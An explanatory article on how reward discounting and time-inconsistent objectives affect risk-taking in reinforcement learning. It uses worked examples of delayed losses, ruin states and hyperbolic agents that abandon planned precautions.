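# How discounting and time-inconsistent objectives affect risk-taking in reinforcement learning

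## Reward, discounting and attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Over many trials, the agent shifts towards behaviour that brings a larger total reward. In nearly all such systems, the designer also discounts rewards, so that each counts for less the longer the agent must wait for it.

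Designers mostly adopted discounting because it made the mathematics and the training work. But discounting shrinks distant losses as much as distant rewards, and actions often bring gains at once and damage later. An agent may therefore take or avoid a risk because of how its designer weighted time, even if the designer built in no attitude to risk.

### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example with three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The agent returns to the start from both the good state and the bad state. Its only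 real choice is at the start, where, say, one action leads to the good state with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2.

A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Returns vary by chance from run to run, so the usual agent maximises the expected return. The value function gives the expected return from each starting state.

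Take γ = 0.95 and the better action. The three values then have to fit together:

- v(start) = 0.95 × [0.8 × v(good) + 0.2 × v(bad)]
- v(good) = 1 + 0.95 × v(start)
- v(bad) = 0.95 × v(start)

The solution is about 7.8 for the start, 8.4 for the good state and 7.4 for the bad one. The start is worth only 1.9 under the worse action. Each line is an instance of the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. In every state, the best policy picks the action that maximizes this sum. Many learning algorithms mostly apply this equation repeatedly, replacing old value estimates with the right-hand side until the estimates converge.

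### Discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward that arrives t steps from now, with d(0) = 1. In the exponential form used in the example above, d(t) = γ^t, each step of delay reduces the weight by the same fraction. In the hyperbolic form, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), that fraction shrinks as the delay grows. Psychologists fitted the hyperbolic form to the choices of people and animals.

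Economists often prefer a third form, the quasi-hyperbolic, which applies a one-off penalty to all delayed rewards and then discounts exponentially: d(t) = bγ^t for every t after 0, with b below 1. (Economists usually write β for b, but β below stands for risk aversion.) Phelps and Pollak devised it to describe how much one generation cares about the others, as *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) recounts. Laibson later used it to describe a single person's pull towards the present, and *Temptation* (2024) presents this interpretation alongside the exponential model. The form appeals partly because it is convenient, since it approximates hyperbolic discounting in discrete time and stays easy to analyse (*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, 2026).

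| Steps of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.774 | 0.599 | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.091 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, b = 0.6, γ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.570 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.046 | 0.004 |

With these numbers, the hyperbolic agent looks far more impatient than the exponential agent for most of the table, but from step 88 onwards it gives more weight to a reward or a loss. Which of the two is more patient therefore depends on the delay.

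For choices between an earlier and a later reward, the ratio d(t+1)/d(t), which is the share of value that remains after one more step of waiting, matters more than the weight d(t) itself. Under exponential discounting, the ratio is γ at every delay. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) points out that under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, it rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at t = 9. It keeps rising towards 1 at longer delays.

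They illustrate the consequence with a choice between $1 at time t and $1.10 one step later. An exponential agent waits if 1.10 × γ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.909, whatever the value of t. At t = 0, the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 compares $1 with 1.10 × 0.5 = $0.55 and takes the dollar. If the same choice is a year away and each step is a day, it compares 1/366 with 1.10/367, or 0.00273 with 0.00300, and prefers to wait. Its preference switches at t = 9, where the discount ratio of 10/11 exactly offsets the ten per cent premium. Any k above 0.1 produces such a reversal, always within the first ten steps. The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table also reverses its preference. It values the later payment at $0.63 when the alternative is an immediate dollar, but at 4.5 per cent more than the earlier payment once both are in the future.

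The agent had planned to wait for $1.10, but when day 365 arrives the dollar is immediate and the agent takes it, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. Such an objective is called time-inconsistent, because a plan that is best now may stop being best later. Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend only on the length of the delay, only the exponential avoids this. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites this result and gives the same example with $1 million and $1.1 million. It uses large sums because people's discount rates vary with the size of the reward, so real people might not reverse their choice for $1 and $1.10. The paper also defends hyperbolic discounting as a reasonable response to not knowing how dangerous the environment is.

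### The effective horizon and the reasons for discounting

The effective horizon of an agent that discounts exponentially measures how far ahead it looks, and equals the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, the infinite future has the same total weight as 20 undiscounted steps. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses a series of discount factors from 0.5 to 0.998, each roughly doubling the previous horizon, from 2 steps up to 512.

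Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.95, rewards from step 20 onwards hold 36 per cent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen share of the weight. If that share is one per cent, γ = 0.95 gives 90 steps. Hyperbolic weights have no horizon in either sense because their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so a steady income for ever would have infinite value. Moghimi and colleagues therefore begin their treatment of general discount functions with problems that have a known last step.

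*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) separates the reasons for discounting into two groups. In one group, the discount is part of the problem itself. It may reflect the interest that money received now can earn, at a rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, which is about 5.3 per cent for γ = 0.95. It may also reflect a process that stops at random. If the process has a chance 1 − γ of ending at each step, the expected undiscounted total up to the end equals the expected discounted total with no end, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a hazard rate of five per cent per step.

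That equivalence holds only if the chance of termination does not depend on what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that γ may describe termination badly where it depends on states or actions, as it does in a catastrophe that the agent can cause or avoid. A constant γ applies the same five per cent chance of termination to a careful policy and a reckless one. The model must therefore represent the reckless policy's extra danger separately, as a loss or as an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave.

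More often the designer imposes the discount to make the problem tractable. Discounting keeps infinite sums finite. It also guarantees convergence, because each Bellman update shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of value estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates reach the same answer from any starting point. Convergence is slower the closer γ is to 1, and Grand-Clément notes that the computation most algorithms need grows with 1/(1 − γ). Discounting the far future also makes the training signal steadier, since the same action in the same state can lead to very different returns depending on what happens afterwards. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) acknowledges that this biases the objective. A designer who settles on γ = 0.95 because training is stable there has also decided, perhaps without noticing, to count a disaster 100 steps away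 at 0.6 per cent of its size.

None of this shows that a fixed γ expresses what anyone wants. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) argues that nobody had established that a fixed γ is suitable for general use, and gives a case where it fails. An agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. The designer values a life on the low path at 100, on the high path at 50 and on the middle path at 0. Pitis adds plausible values for four plans that switch paths, making seven plans in all. When a three-state model with γ = 0.9 is fitted to five of them, it values the remaining two, each a life on a single path, at −30 and −20, which reverses the designer's order, and no other fixed γ below 1 corrects this.

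The discount factor γ can determine whether an agent accepts a later loss. In the "hazard fork" of Samiei and colleagues, both branches are deterministic. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so the agent chooses it despite the loss. A very impatient agent chooses the left branch because the 50 is too far off, and a very patient one does so because the gain and the loss nearly cancel. Caution therefore need not rise steadily with patience. Dewanto and Gallagher report that Smallwood proved a more general result in 1966, showing that the range of γ in a finite problem splits into a finite number of intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each.

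### Attitudes to risk

Consider a gamble that yields a gain of 1 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 50 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. A risk-neutral agent considers only the expected value, so it accepts. A risk-averse agent may refuse, because it will give up some expected value for less spread or a milder worst case.

The entropic risk measure, −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)], is the sure amount that an agent with exponential utility values as much as the gamble. Here E denotes the expectation, G is the random outcome and β > 0 is the coefficient of risk aversion. At β = 0.01 the gamble is worth 0.34 and the agent still accepts it, but at β = 0.1 it is worth −8.7 and the agent declines. The measure approaches the expected outcome as β shrinks to zero, and the worst possible outcome, here −50, as β grows without limit. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted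 MDPs* (2025) gives both limits.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the worst five per cent of cases for this gamble, one fifth are losses of 50 and the rest are gains of 1, so the CVaR is −9.2.

The entropic measure is the most widely used risk measure in sequential problems, according to the survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023). One reason is that it fits a step-by-step recursion like the Bellman equation. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that practitioners often prefer measures such as CVaR, although optimising CVaR over many steps remains hard. Under the entropic measure, an agent's caution also depends on the size of the stakes, so discounting can make the agent less cautious about later rewards by shrinking them.

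An observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot easily tell its attitude to risk from the effects of discounting. Moghimi and colleagues built a grid in which an agent commits to one of six targets at different distances. The nearest pays 40 or nothing with equal chance, weighted by d(1), and the next pays 70 or nothing, weighted by d(3). A risk-neutral agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.8 values them at 16.0 and 17.9 and chooses the second. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the values become 10.0 and 8.75. The agent now chooses the first gamble, which has a smaller spread and a smaller average prize, so it looks cautious though it is still risk-neutral. "Apparent risk attitude" is a useful name for the attitude the observer would infer, whatever the cause.

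### Where time weights enter

Discounting can also apply to rewards the agent has already received. In *Discounting the Past*, Dohmen and Trivedi (2021) study a score in which the latest reward counts fully and older ones count less, so that after n steps the reward from step i has weight γ^(n−i). They compare this score to a politician's reputation, which depends on what the public still remembers. A disaster therefore counts less against the agent as time passes.

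An agent that does not know the odds must estimate them from experience. A common method moves the estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new outcome, so an outcome observed m trials ago has weight α(1 − α)^m. These weights shrink geometrically, as in exponential discounting, but they change what the agent expects to happen and not its objective. Even an agent with a sound objective can therefore underestimate a gamble's risk and take it if its last large loss was long enough ago.

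Suppose a loss occurs at step 5 of a run, with discount factor γ = 0.9 and learning rate α = 0.1. At step 0, an agent that discounts the future gives the loss a weight of 0.59. At step 20, a score that discounts the past gives it a weight of 0.21, and a running estimate that takes in one outcome per step gives it 0.02. A designer who wants severe losses to count for more has to know which of these weights to change, since raising γ in the objective does not increase the loss's weight in the running estimate.

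In the cases that matter for safety, the agent can collect a small gain g at each step, but each time it does, it has a probability p of incurring a far larger loss L. The loss arrives D steps later and may end all later reward. Which time weights lead the agent to keep taking the gains, and which lead it to refuse them? Can a designer choose the weights so that training penalises the catastrophe as heavily as it deserves?

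## Discounting and rare losses when the agent is neutral to risk

### When a delayed loss deters the agent

Suppose an agent can take a gain g now, but doing so brings a probability p of a loss L that arrives D steps later. A risk-neutral agent compares discounted expected values. The gain counts in full because d(0) = 1, and the loss counts for its size times its probability times its time weight, so the agent accepts if

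g > p · L · d(D).

The smallest loss that deters the agent is therefore g/(p · d(D)). For a gain of 1 and a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that does not discount refuses any loss above 1,000. Discounting raises that limit by an amount that depends on the delay.

| Smallest loss that deters (g = 1, p = 0.001) | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 1,106 | 2,730 | 23 million |
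| Exponential, γ = 0.999 | 1,010 | 1,105 | 2,720 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The agent with γ = 0.99 and the hyperbolic agent both discount by about one per cent for the first step of delay, and their limits still barely differ at ten steps. But every further 100 steps multiplies the exponential agent's limit by about 2.7 and adds only 1,000 to the hyperbolic agent's. At a delay of 1,000 steps, the exponential agent will therefore risk a loss about 2,100 times as large as the hyperbolic agent will. Raising γ to 0.999 slows this growth but doesn't solve the problem, because the limit still reaches about 22 million at a delay of 10,000 steps.

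The same rule applies when the offer is repeated, as long as the loss does not affect later rewards. Each round brings its own gain and its own delayed risk, so an agent that accepts once accepts every time. Suppose each round brings a gain of 1 and a risk of losing 10,000 after 1,000 steps, with an expected loss of 10 before discounting. At γ = 0.99, the discounted expected loss is 0.0004 per round, so the agent keeps accepting even though it loses, on average, ten times what it gains. The hyperbolic agent also accepts, but narrowly, because its discounted expected loss is 0.91 per round.

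The same shrinkage affects methods that measure danger directly. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) measures the risk that a policy ends in an error state, and considers discounting that risk at the same rate as the rewards to stop the learning algorithm from oscillating. The discounted risk never exceeds the true risk, and it gives more weight to errors in the near future. A certain failure 100 steps away has a discounted risk of only 0.37 at γ = 0.99. The paper suggests keeping two estimates for every state, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one for checking the safety limit.

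Bringing γ closer to 1 also works in principle. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that, for problems in which the agent sees its state only partly, the discounted reward matches the probability of never entering a bad state to within any chosen tolerance if γ is close enough to 1. But the required γ can be so close to 1 that learning is slow. To count a loss 1,000 steps away at 99 per cent of its size, for example, γ must be about 0.99999, which gives an effective horizon of about 100,000 steps. A designer who knows the delay could instead multiply the penalty by 1/d(D), but the delay is often unknown.

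### Why discounting is not risk aversion

In the acceptance rule, p and L appear only as a product, and d depends only on the delay. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, a certain loss of 2 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 2 million both have a discounted expected loss of 0.73. A risk-averse agent would treat the second as far worse. Discounting reduces the weight an agent gives to all late losses, and it affects rare disasters only because they often come late.

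If the gain and the loss arrive together, both are multiplied by the same time weight d(D), which cancels. The agent therefore accepts if g > pL, however impatient it is. The gamble described earlier, with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 50, remains acceptable to a risk-neutral agent at any delay and under any discount function that stays above zero.

Discounting shrinks delayed jackpots in the same way as delayed losses. Suppose a ticket costs 1 now and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 2,000 after 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted prize is 0.73, so the agent does not buy the ticket. The same agent accepts 1 now in exchange for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000 after 100 steps. An observer would call the agent cautious after seeing only the first choice, or reckless after seeing only the second. Without discounting, a risk-neutral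 agent reverses both choices, because the expected prize and the expected loss are both 2. A strongly risk-averse agent refuses both gambles.

An agent can also take serious risks without discounting. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) simulates a car on a grid that loses 1 point per step and 40 for a crash, and earns 300 at the goal. The direct route takes 91 steps and crosses twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2 per cent chance of a crash, or about 13.5 per cent in total. The shortest safe detour takes 136 steps. The direct route has an expected return of 169.4 and the detour 164, so an agent that maximises expected return drives through the hazard. It does so because the crash penalty is low; at about 80 points instead of 40, the two routes would have equal expected returns. Discounting would favour the direct route further, since it reaches the goal 45 steps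 sooner.

A designer cannot always imitate risk aversion by choosing the rewards and discounts. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which goals an agent can pursue by maximising an expected sum of rewards, even when the discount may vary from one transition to the next. One of their examples falls outside that class. Chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then picks an action that pays 0 or 1. The goal is to maximise the average total minus a penalty for its variance. If the two chance rewards are equally likely and the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, the best policy picks 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so the total is always 1.

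A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, because the state does not record the first reward. But when rewards and discounts depend only on the latest step, some policy of this kind is always optimal for a risk-neutral agent, so no such rewards and discounts can make the opposite-picking policy the only optimal one. Bowling and colleagues note that adding the rewards already received to the state fixes the example.

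Discounting does not rule out risk aversion. Alexander and Sobel, in *Preferences, Risk Neutrality and Risk-Sensitive Mdps*, prove that four axioms about preferences imply discounting. These axioms imply a linear utility, and hence risk neutrality, only if the converse of one of them also holds. A designer can therefore choose how an agent discounts separately from its attitude to risk.

A lower discount factor does make an agent pessimistic in one sense. In *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) study agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded data. They prove that optimising with the lower factor (1 − ε)γ is equivalent to keeping γ and optimising for the worst case in a set of possible environments. In each environment, with probability ε at every step, the next state is drawn from some arbitrary distribution regardless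 of the agent's action. In the worst case, that draw always gives the worst state.

This mishap is equally likely after every action, so it lowers all their values by the same amount, which doesn't change their ranking. Its only effect on the agent's choice is to put less weight on the future. Hu and colleagues found that this can help when data are limited, and it is a form of caution about a poorly known world. But it does not single out the dangerous action, and it makes the agent give less weight to a delayed loss that its own action would cause. With ε = 0.05, an agent with γ = 0.99 behaves as if γ were 0.9405, and the smallest loss that deters it at a delay of 100 steps rises from 2,730 to about 460,000.

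### Losses that end all later reward

Death, destruction or a permanent shutdown costs the agent everything it would have earned afterwards. Let the agent receive r per step while it survives, and let a risky action add g per step but end the process with probability p per step. Playing safe for ever is worth r/(1 − γ). Under the risky action, a reward t steps ahead arrives only if the agent has survived t rounds of danger, so its weight is γ^t(1 − p)^t and the whole stream is worth (r + g)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Comparing the two, risk pays if

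p < g(1 − γ)/(rγ).

The discount factor γ can stand for the chance that an episode continues, as in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A real chance of death therefore acts as extra discounting, but only for a policy that runs that risk.

The threshold is the same if the agent takes the risky action only once. The agent gains g but risks losing all later rewards, which have a discounted value of rγ/(1 − γ). The table uses r = 1 and g = 0.1, so the risky action raises the reward by 10%.

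| Discount factor γ | Worth of all later rewards | Highest death chance accepted per step | Average lifetime at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.011 | 90 steps |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.001 | 990 steps |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.0001 | 9,990 steps |

An agent that is ten times as patient accepts about a tenth of the risk. In the delayed-loss case, patience could at most restore a loss to its full size L. Here it makes the loss itself larger, so the acceptable risk falls towards zero as γ approaches 1. But at any fixed γ below 1 some risk remains acceptable, and even a small chance of death per step accumulates. An agent with γ = 0.99 that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of death per step has a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 steps.

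A hyperbolic agent with an infinite horizon would refuse every such risk, because its discount weights sum to infinity. With 1,000 steps left and k = 0.01, its later rewards are worth 239, compared with 99 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.99. It therefore accepts a chance of death of at most 0.0004 on a single risky step, while the exponential agent accepts up to 0.001. However, the hyperbolic agent may plan a precaution and then reverse its preference before the time comes to take it.

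The end state can also have a negative reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a bad state gives a reward of −10 at every step forever. A safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to the bad state. At γ = 0.9, the risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so it chooses the risky one. (The safe action has a positive value because the agent can still gamble at the next step.) Replacing r in the threshold with 10, the agent's potential loss per step, gives a highest acceptable chance of 0.011, just above the actual chance of 0.01. With γ above 10/11, or about 0.909, the same agent chooses the safe action. An agent with exponential utility refuses the gamble even at γ = 0.9, because it values the risky action at −47.6 in the version that Thoppe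 and colleagues compute.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a one per cent chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, because the time saved outweighs the risk of losing the delivery. But a robot that always goes through the crowd will almost surely be destroyed eventually. Baumann and colleagues use the example to show that an average over many robots can differ from what one robot experiences over a long life.

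They leave discounting out of the example and call its proper treatment an open question. If the designer discounts at every time step and counts each trip's points when the trip ends, the robot prefers the direct route through the crowd at any γ below about 0.9992. This threshold corresponds to a horizon of more than 1,200 steps, or 120 direct trips. The robot chooses the safe route only at such a high γ because it can make two direct trips in the time of one safe trip.

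The threshold also depends on r, which changes if the same constant is added to every reward. In a process that never ends, this doesn't affect the agent's choices, but if death stops the rewards, it changes the value of staying alive. Adding 9 to every reward in the table makes r = 10 and cuts the acceptable risk to a tenth, while subtracting 2 makes r = −1, so that dying is better for the agent than staying alive. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment and for which death amounts to zero reward for ever. The agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if rewards cannot be negative and some action still has a positive value, but it seeks such actions out if all rewards are negative.

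An agent of this kind counts its own death only as the loss of its future reward. At γ = 0.99 and r = 1 that loss is 99, regardless of how the event affects anyone else. If the accident that destroys a robot would also injure people, the designer has to include the injury as a separate loss. The acceptance rule then applies to that loss too, and discounting reduces it more the later it occurs.

Patience made the agent more careful in the cases above because each risk brought only a brief gain but threatened all later reward. If a successful gamble raises the agent's income for ever, patience can make it more willing to gamble. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, consider an agent that should keep returning to a good state and earns 1 on each visit. One action guarantees a visit every second step. The other leads, with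 probability α, to a visit at every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. The first is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and the second α/(1 − γ), so the agent gambles if α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). That threshold is about 67 per cent at γ = 0.5 and slightly more than 50 per cent at γ = 0.99. The paper gives one half as the bound for every γ, but its formula yields that only as γ approaches 1. Success doubles the agent's rate of reward for ever, so patience increases the value of that gain as well as the size of the possible loss.

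Their remedy, "eventual discounting", applies the factor γ only to steps spent in the good state, so the time between visits is not discounted. The guaranteed action is then worth 1/(1 − γ) and the gamble α/(1 − γ), so the agent avoids any chance of permanent failure. *RECREG* (2026) applies the idea to safety rules and leaves the time before a violation undiscounted. Every run that breaks the rule then receives the same penalty, 1/(1 − γ), whether the violation comes early or late, and the paper proves that the policy with the lowest expected penalty is as safe as any policy can be. This guarantee depends on the objective counting only violations. If it also includes ordinary gains, someone must again decide how much gain justifies how much risk.

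### Caution and gambling near ruin

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies a case where, unlike in the earlier ones, the danger depends on how well the agent is doing. The agent has a reserve, and if the reserve reaches zero, the agent enters an absorbing state with a fixed penalty. Until then, it chooses at each step between a safe action, which changes the reserve by a known amount, and a gamble, which adds g with probability 1 − p or subtracts L with probability p. The reward is the change in the reserve, so nothing in the objective favours or penalises risk.

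When prospects are good, this agent is cautious near ruin. In Chen's main example, the safe action adds 1 to the agent's reserve, while the gamble adds 24 with probability 0.65 or removes 30 with probability 0.35. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would always take it. With γ = 0.95 and a ruin penalty of 100, the optimal agent plays safe in the 30 states nearest to ruin, exactly those where one loss would ruin it, and gambles when it has more than 30 in reserve.

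The value of a state follows an S-shaped curve as the reserve grows. Below 30, each safe step brings the agent closer to having enough reserve for the profitable gamble. Discounting makes each step worth more than the one before, so the curve gets steeper. Above 30, the agent is already gambling and extra reserve adds less and less value, so the curve flattens.

When decline is certain, the agent does the opposite. In the second example, the safe action removes 16 per step, while the gamble adds 30 with probability 0.4 or removes 50 with probability 0.6, for an average loss of 18. The safe action loses 2 less per step on average, but both actions eventually lead to ruin. In the 16 states nearest to ruin, where one more safe step would be the last, the agent gambles. The ruin penalty is 100,000, and at γ = 0.95 each step of delay reduces its present value by 5%, which is far more than the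 extra 2 points the agent loses on average by gambling. Chen calls this the "hail Mary" effect. It depends on discounting, because an agent that did not discount would gain nothing from delaying a certain penalty.

The two patterns resemble those in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In that theory, people avoid risk when they stand to gain, seek it when they stand to lose, and feel losses about 2.25 times as strongly as equal gains. Chen defines a comparable ratio for the agent: the fall in a state's value after losing L, divided by the rise after winning g. Far from ruin, this ratio approaches a constant.

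To find that constant, note that an agent with a large reserve always gambles. Let u(S) be the amount by which the value of reserve S falls short of what it would be if ruin did not exist. The Bellman equation then becomes u(S) = γ[(1 − p)u(S + g) + p·u(S − L)]. If every additional g in reserve multiplies the shortfall by a factor z between 0 and 1, then z must satisfy

γ[(1 − p)z + p·z^(−L/g)] = 1,

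and the ratio settles at (z^(−L/g) − 1)/(1 − z).

With equal stakes (L = g), p = 0.35 and γ = 0.95, the condition becomes 0.95(0.65z + 0.35/z) = 1, whose root below 1 is z = 0.467. Equal stakes also simplify the ratio to 1/z, which is 2.14 here. A loss therefore lowers the agent's value by about twice as much as an equal win raises it, even though the rewards are linear. The ratio grows as losses become rarer, from 1.55 at p = 0.45 to 4.34 at p = 0.2.

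This number describes reserves so large that the agent takes every gamble, so it does not measure caution. In Chen's tests, the size of the ruin penalty had no effect on it. With the same equal stakes, the formula gives 2.40 at γ = 0.9 and 1.92 at γ = 0.99, so the less patient agent unexpectedly appears more sensitive to losses. Chen attributes this to impatience, which shrinks the long stream of later winnings more than it shrinks a ruin that may be only a step or two away. Chen also warns against treating the ratio as an estimate of the psychological quantity.

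Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of parameters. The formula matched the ratios from 343 solutions with good prospects, with an R² of 0.999 and a median error of 0.14 per cent. In all 69 declining cases, the agent gambled in the states nearest to ruin. Most of the asymmetry came from the possibility of ruin rather than from unequal stakes, which accounted for at most 26.5 per cent of the ratio's excess over 1 even when L was twice as large as g. Random noise in the transitions, up to half the size of a loss, changed the ratio by less than ten per cent.

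Chen also reproduced the results with a learning agent that did not know the probabilities. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a value estimate for every action in every state and adjusts it after each experience. After 500,000 episodes in each of the two main examples, the correlation between its estimates and the exact values was 0.98 when prospects were good and 1.00 in decline. The safe zone and the last-ditch gambling both appeared.

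The learning test was easy, though. Each episode started from a random reserve and the agent explored on half of its moves, so it had many chances to experience ruin. Losses were also common, following 35 per cent of gambles in one example and 60 per cent in the other. An agent that explored less and faced a one-in-a-thousand disaster might finish training without experiencing it.

The model also makes it unusually easy for the agent to stay safe when prospects are good. In the main example, an agent that takes a loss with more than 30 in reserve still has at least 1, and can rebuild its reserve through safe steps that never fail. The optimal agent therefore never reaches ruin, and never has to weigh a steady income against a small risk that it cannot remove. Chen lists further limits, including a single reserve, only two actions and one kind of ruin, and leaves deep reinforcement learning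 to later work. The result about last-ditch gambling also depends on the assumptions that the agent regards ruin as the worst outcome and that the gamble harms nobody else. If a failed gamble could do more damage than ruin, the designer would have to include that damage in the rewards before the model could predict what the agent would do.

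## Time-inconsistent discounting and abandoned precautions

Beyond some delay, a hyperbolic agent gives losses more weight than any exponential agent does, so it should be more willing to take precautions against them. But it may plan a precaution and then not take it. Suppose k = 1 and, nine steps from now, the agent can give up a reward of 1 to take a precaution. If it doesn't, it faces an expected loss of 5 after another nine steps.

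Nine steps before the payment is due, the cost has a weight of d(9) = 1/10 and counts for 0.10. The loss has a weight of d(18) = 1/19 and counts for 0.26, so the agent plans to pay. It changes its mind one step before the payment is due, when the cost counts for 0.50 and the loss for 0.45. When the payment is due, the cost is immediate and counts for 1, while the loss is nine steps away and counts for 0.5, so the agent keeps its money.

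More generally, let the precaution reduce immediate reward by c and avert an expected loss pL that would arrive D steps later. Far enough in advance, a hyperbolic agent plans to take the precaution whenever pL exceeds c. When the time comes, it does so only if pL exceeds c(1 + kD). It therefore abandons every precaution whose expected benefit lies between these two limits, which are 1 and 10 in the example. A more patient agent with k = 0.01 has the same problem at longer delays. If the loss would come 1,000 steps after the precaution, the agent abandons precautions whose expected benefit is up to 11 times the reward they give up.

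An exponential agent never reverses its plan in this way, because adding n steps of delay discounts both the precaution and the loss by the same factor γⁿ. In the example, it takes the precaution if 5γ⁹ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.836. An agent with γ = 0.8 is also consistent, but it never plans to take the precaution.

### Which weights keep a plan stable

Only exponential weights keep every plan stable in the setting of Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, where weights depend only on the delay. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the weights to change with the agent's age as well. Write d_s(t) for the weight that the agent gives, at step s, to a reward on date t. They prove that the agent keeps its plans in every environment if and only if, for each s, there is a positive constant α_s such that

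d_s(t) = α_s · d₀(t) for every date t from s onwards.

In one direction, the proof is that multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant multiplies every plan's value by that constant, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

Conversely, if the weights at step s are not proportional to those at step 0, then for some pair of dates the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one differs between the two steps. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 on the later date and a reward of r on the earlier date, with r between the two ratios, prefers one option at step 0 and the other at step s.

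The precaution is a choice of this kind. For dates 9 and 18, the ratio is 0.53 at step 0 and 0.10 at step 9. Taking the precaution reduces reward by 0.2 times the expected loss, and 0.2 lies between those two ratios.

Strotz's result follows as a special case. If weights depend only on delay, consistency requires that moving forward one step multiply them all by the same constant, and only exponential weights have that property. The theorem permits many other forms if the weights depend on the calendar date. For example, an agent is consistent if it counts every reward in full up to a fixed final date, or if it gives date t a weight of 1/t². The second agent's horizon grows as it ages.

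Some inconsistent agents add precautions they had planned to skip. For example, suppose an agent gives full weight to the current step and the next nine, and ignores everything later. Nine steps before a payment is due, it counts the payment but not the later loss the payment would prevent, so it plans not to pay. When the payment is due, it counts both and pays. The hyperbolic agent instead drops precautions it had planned to take, because its discount ratio rises with delay.

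Small departures from time-consistent discounting do little harm when rewards are modest. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as regret, which is the value an agent loses by following whatever plan looks best at each later step, judged by its discount weights at the first step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most the sum of the differences between each step's weights and the next step's, plus a small allowance for very late rewards. They also construct cases in which the regret almost reaches this bound.

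Their bound covers an exponential agent that looks only a limited number of steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the regret is at most about 0.004. With a limit of 100 steps, the bound is about 23, out of an attainable total of about 63.

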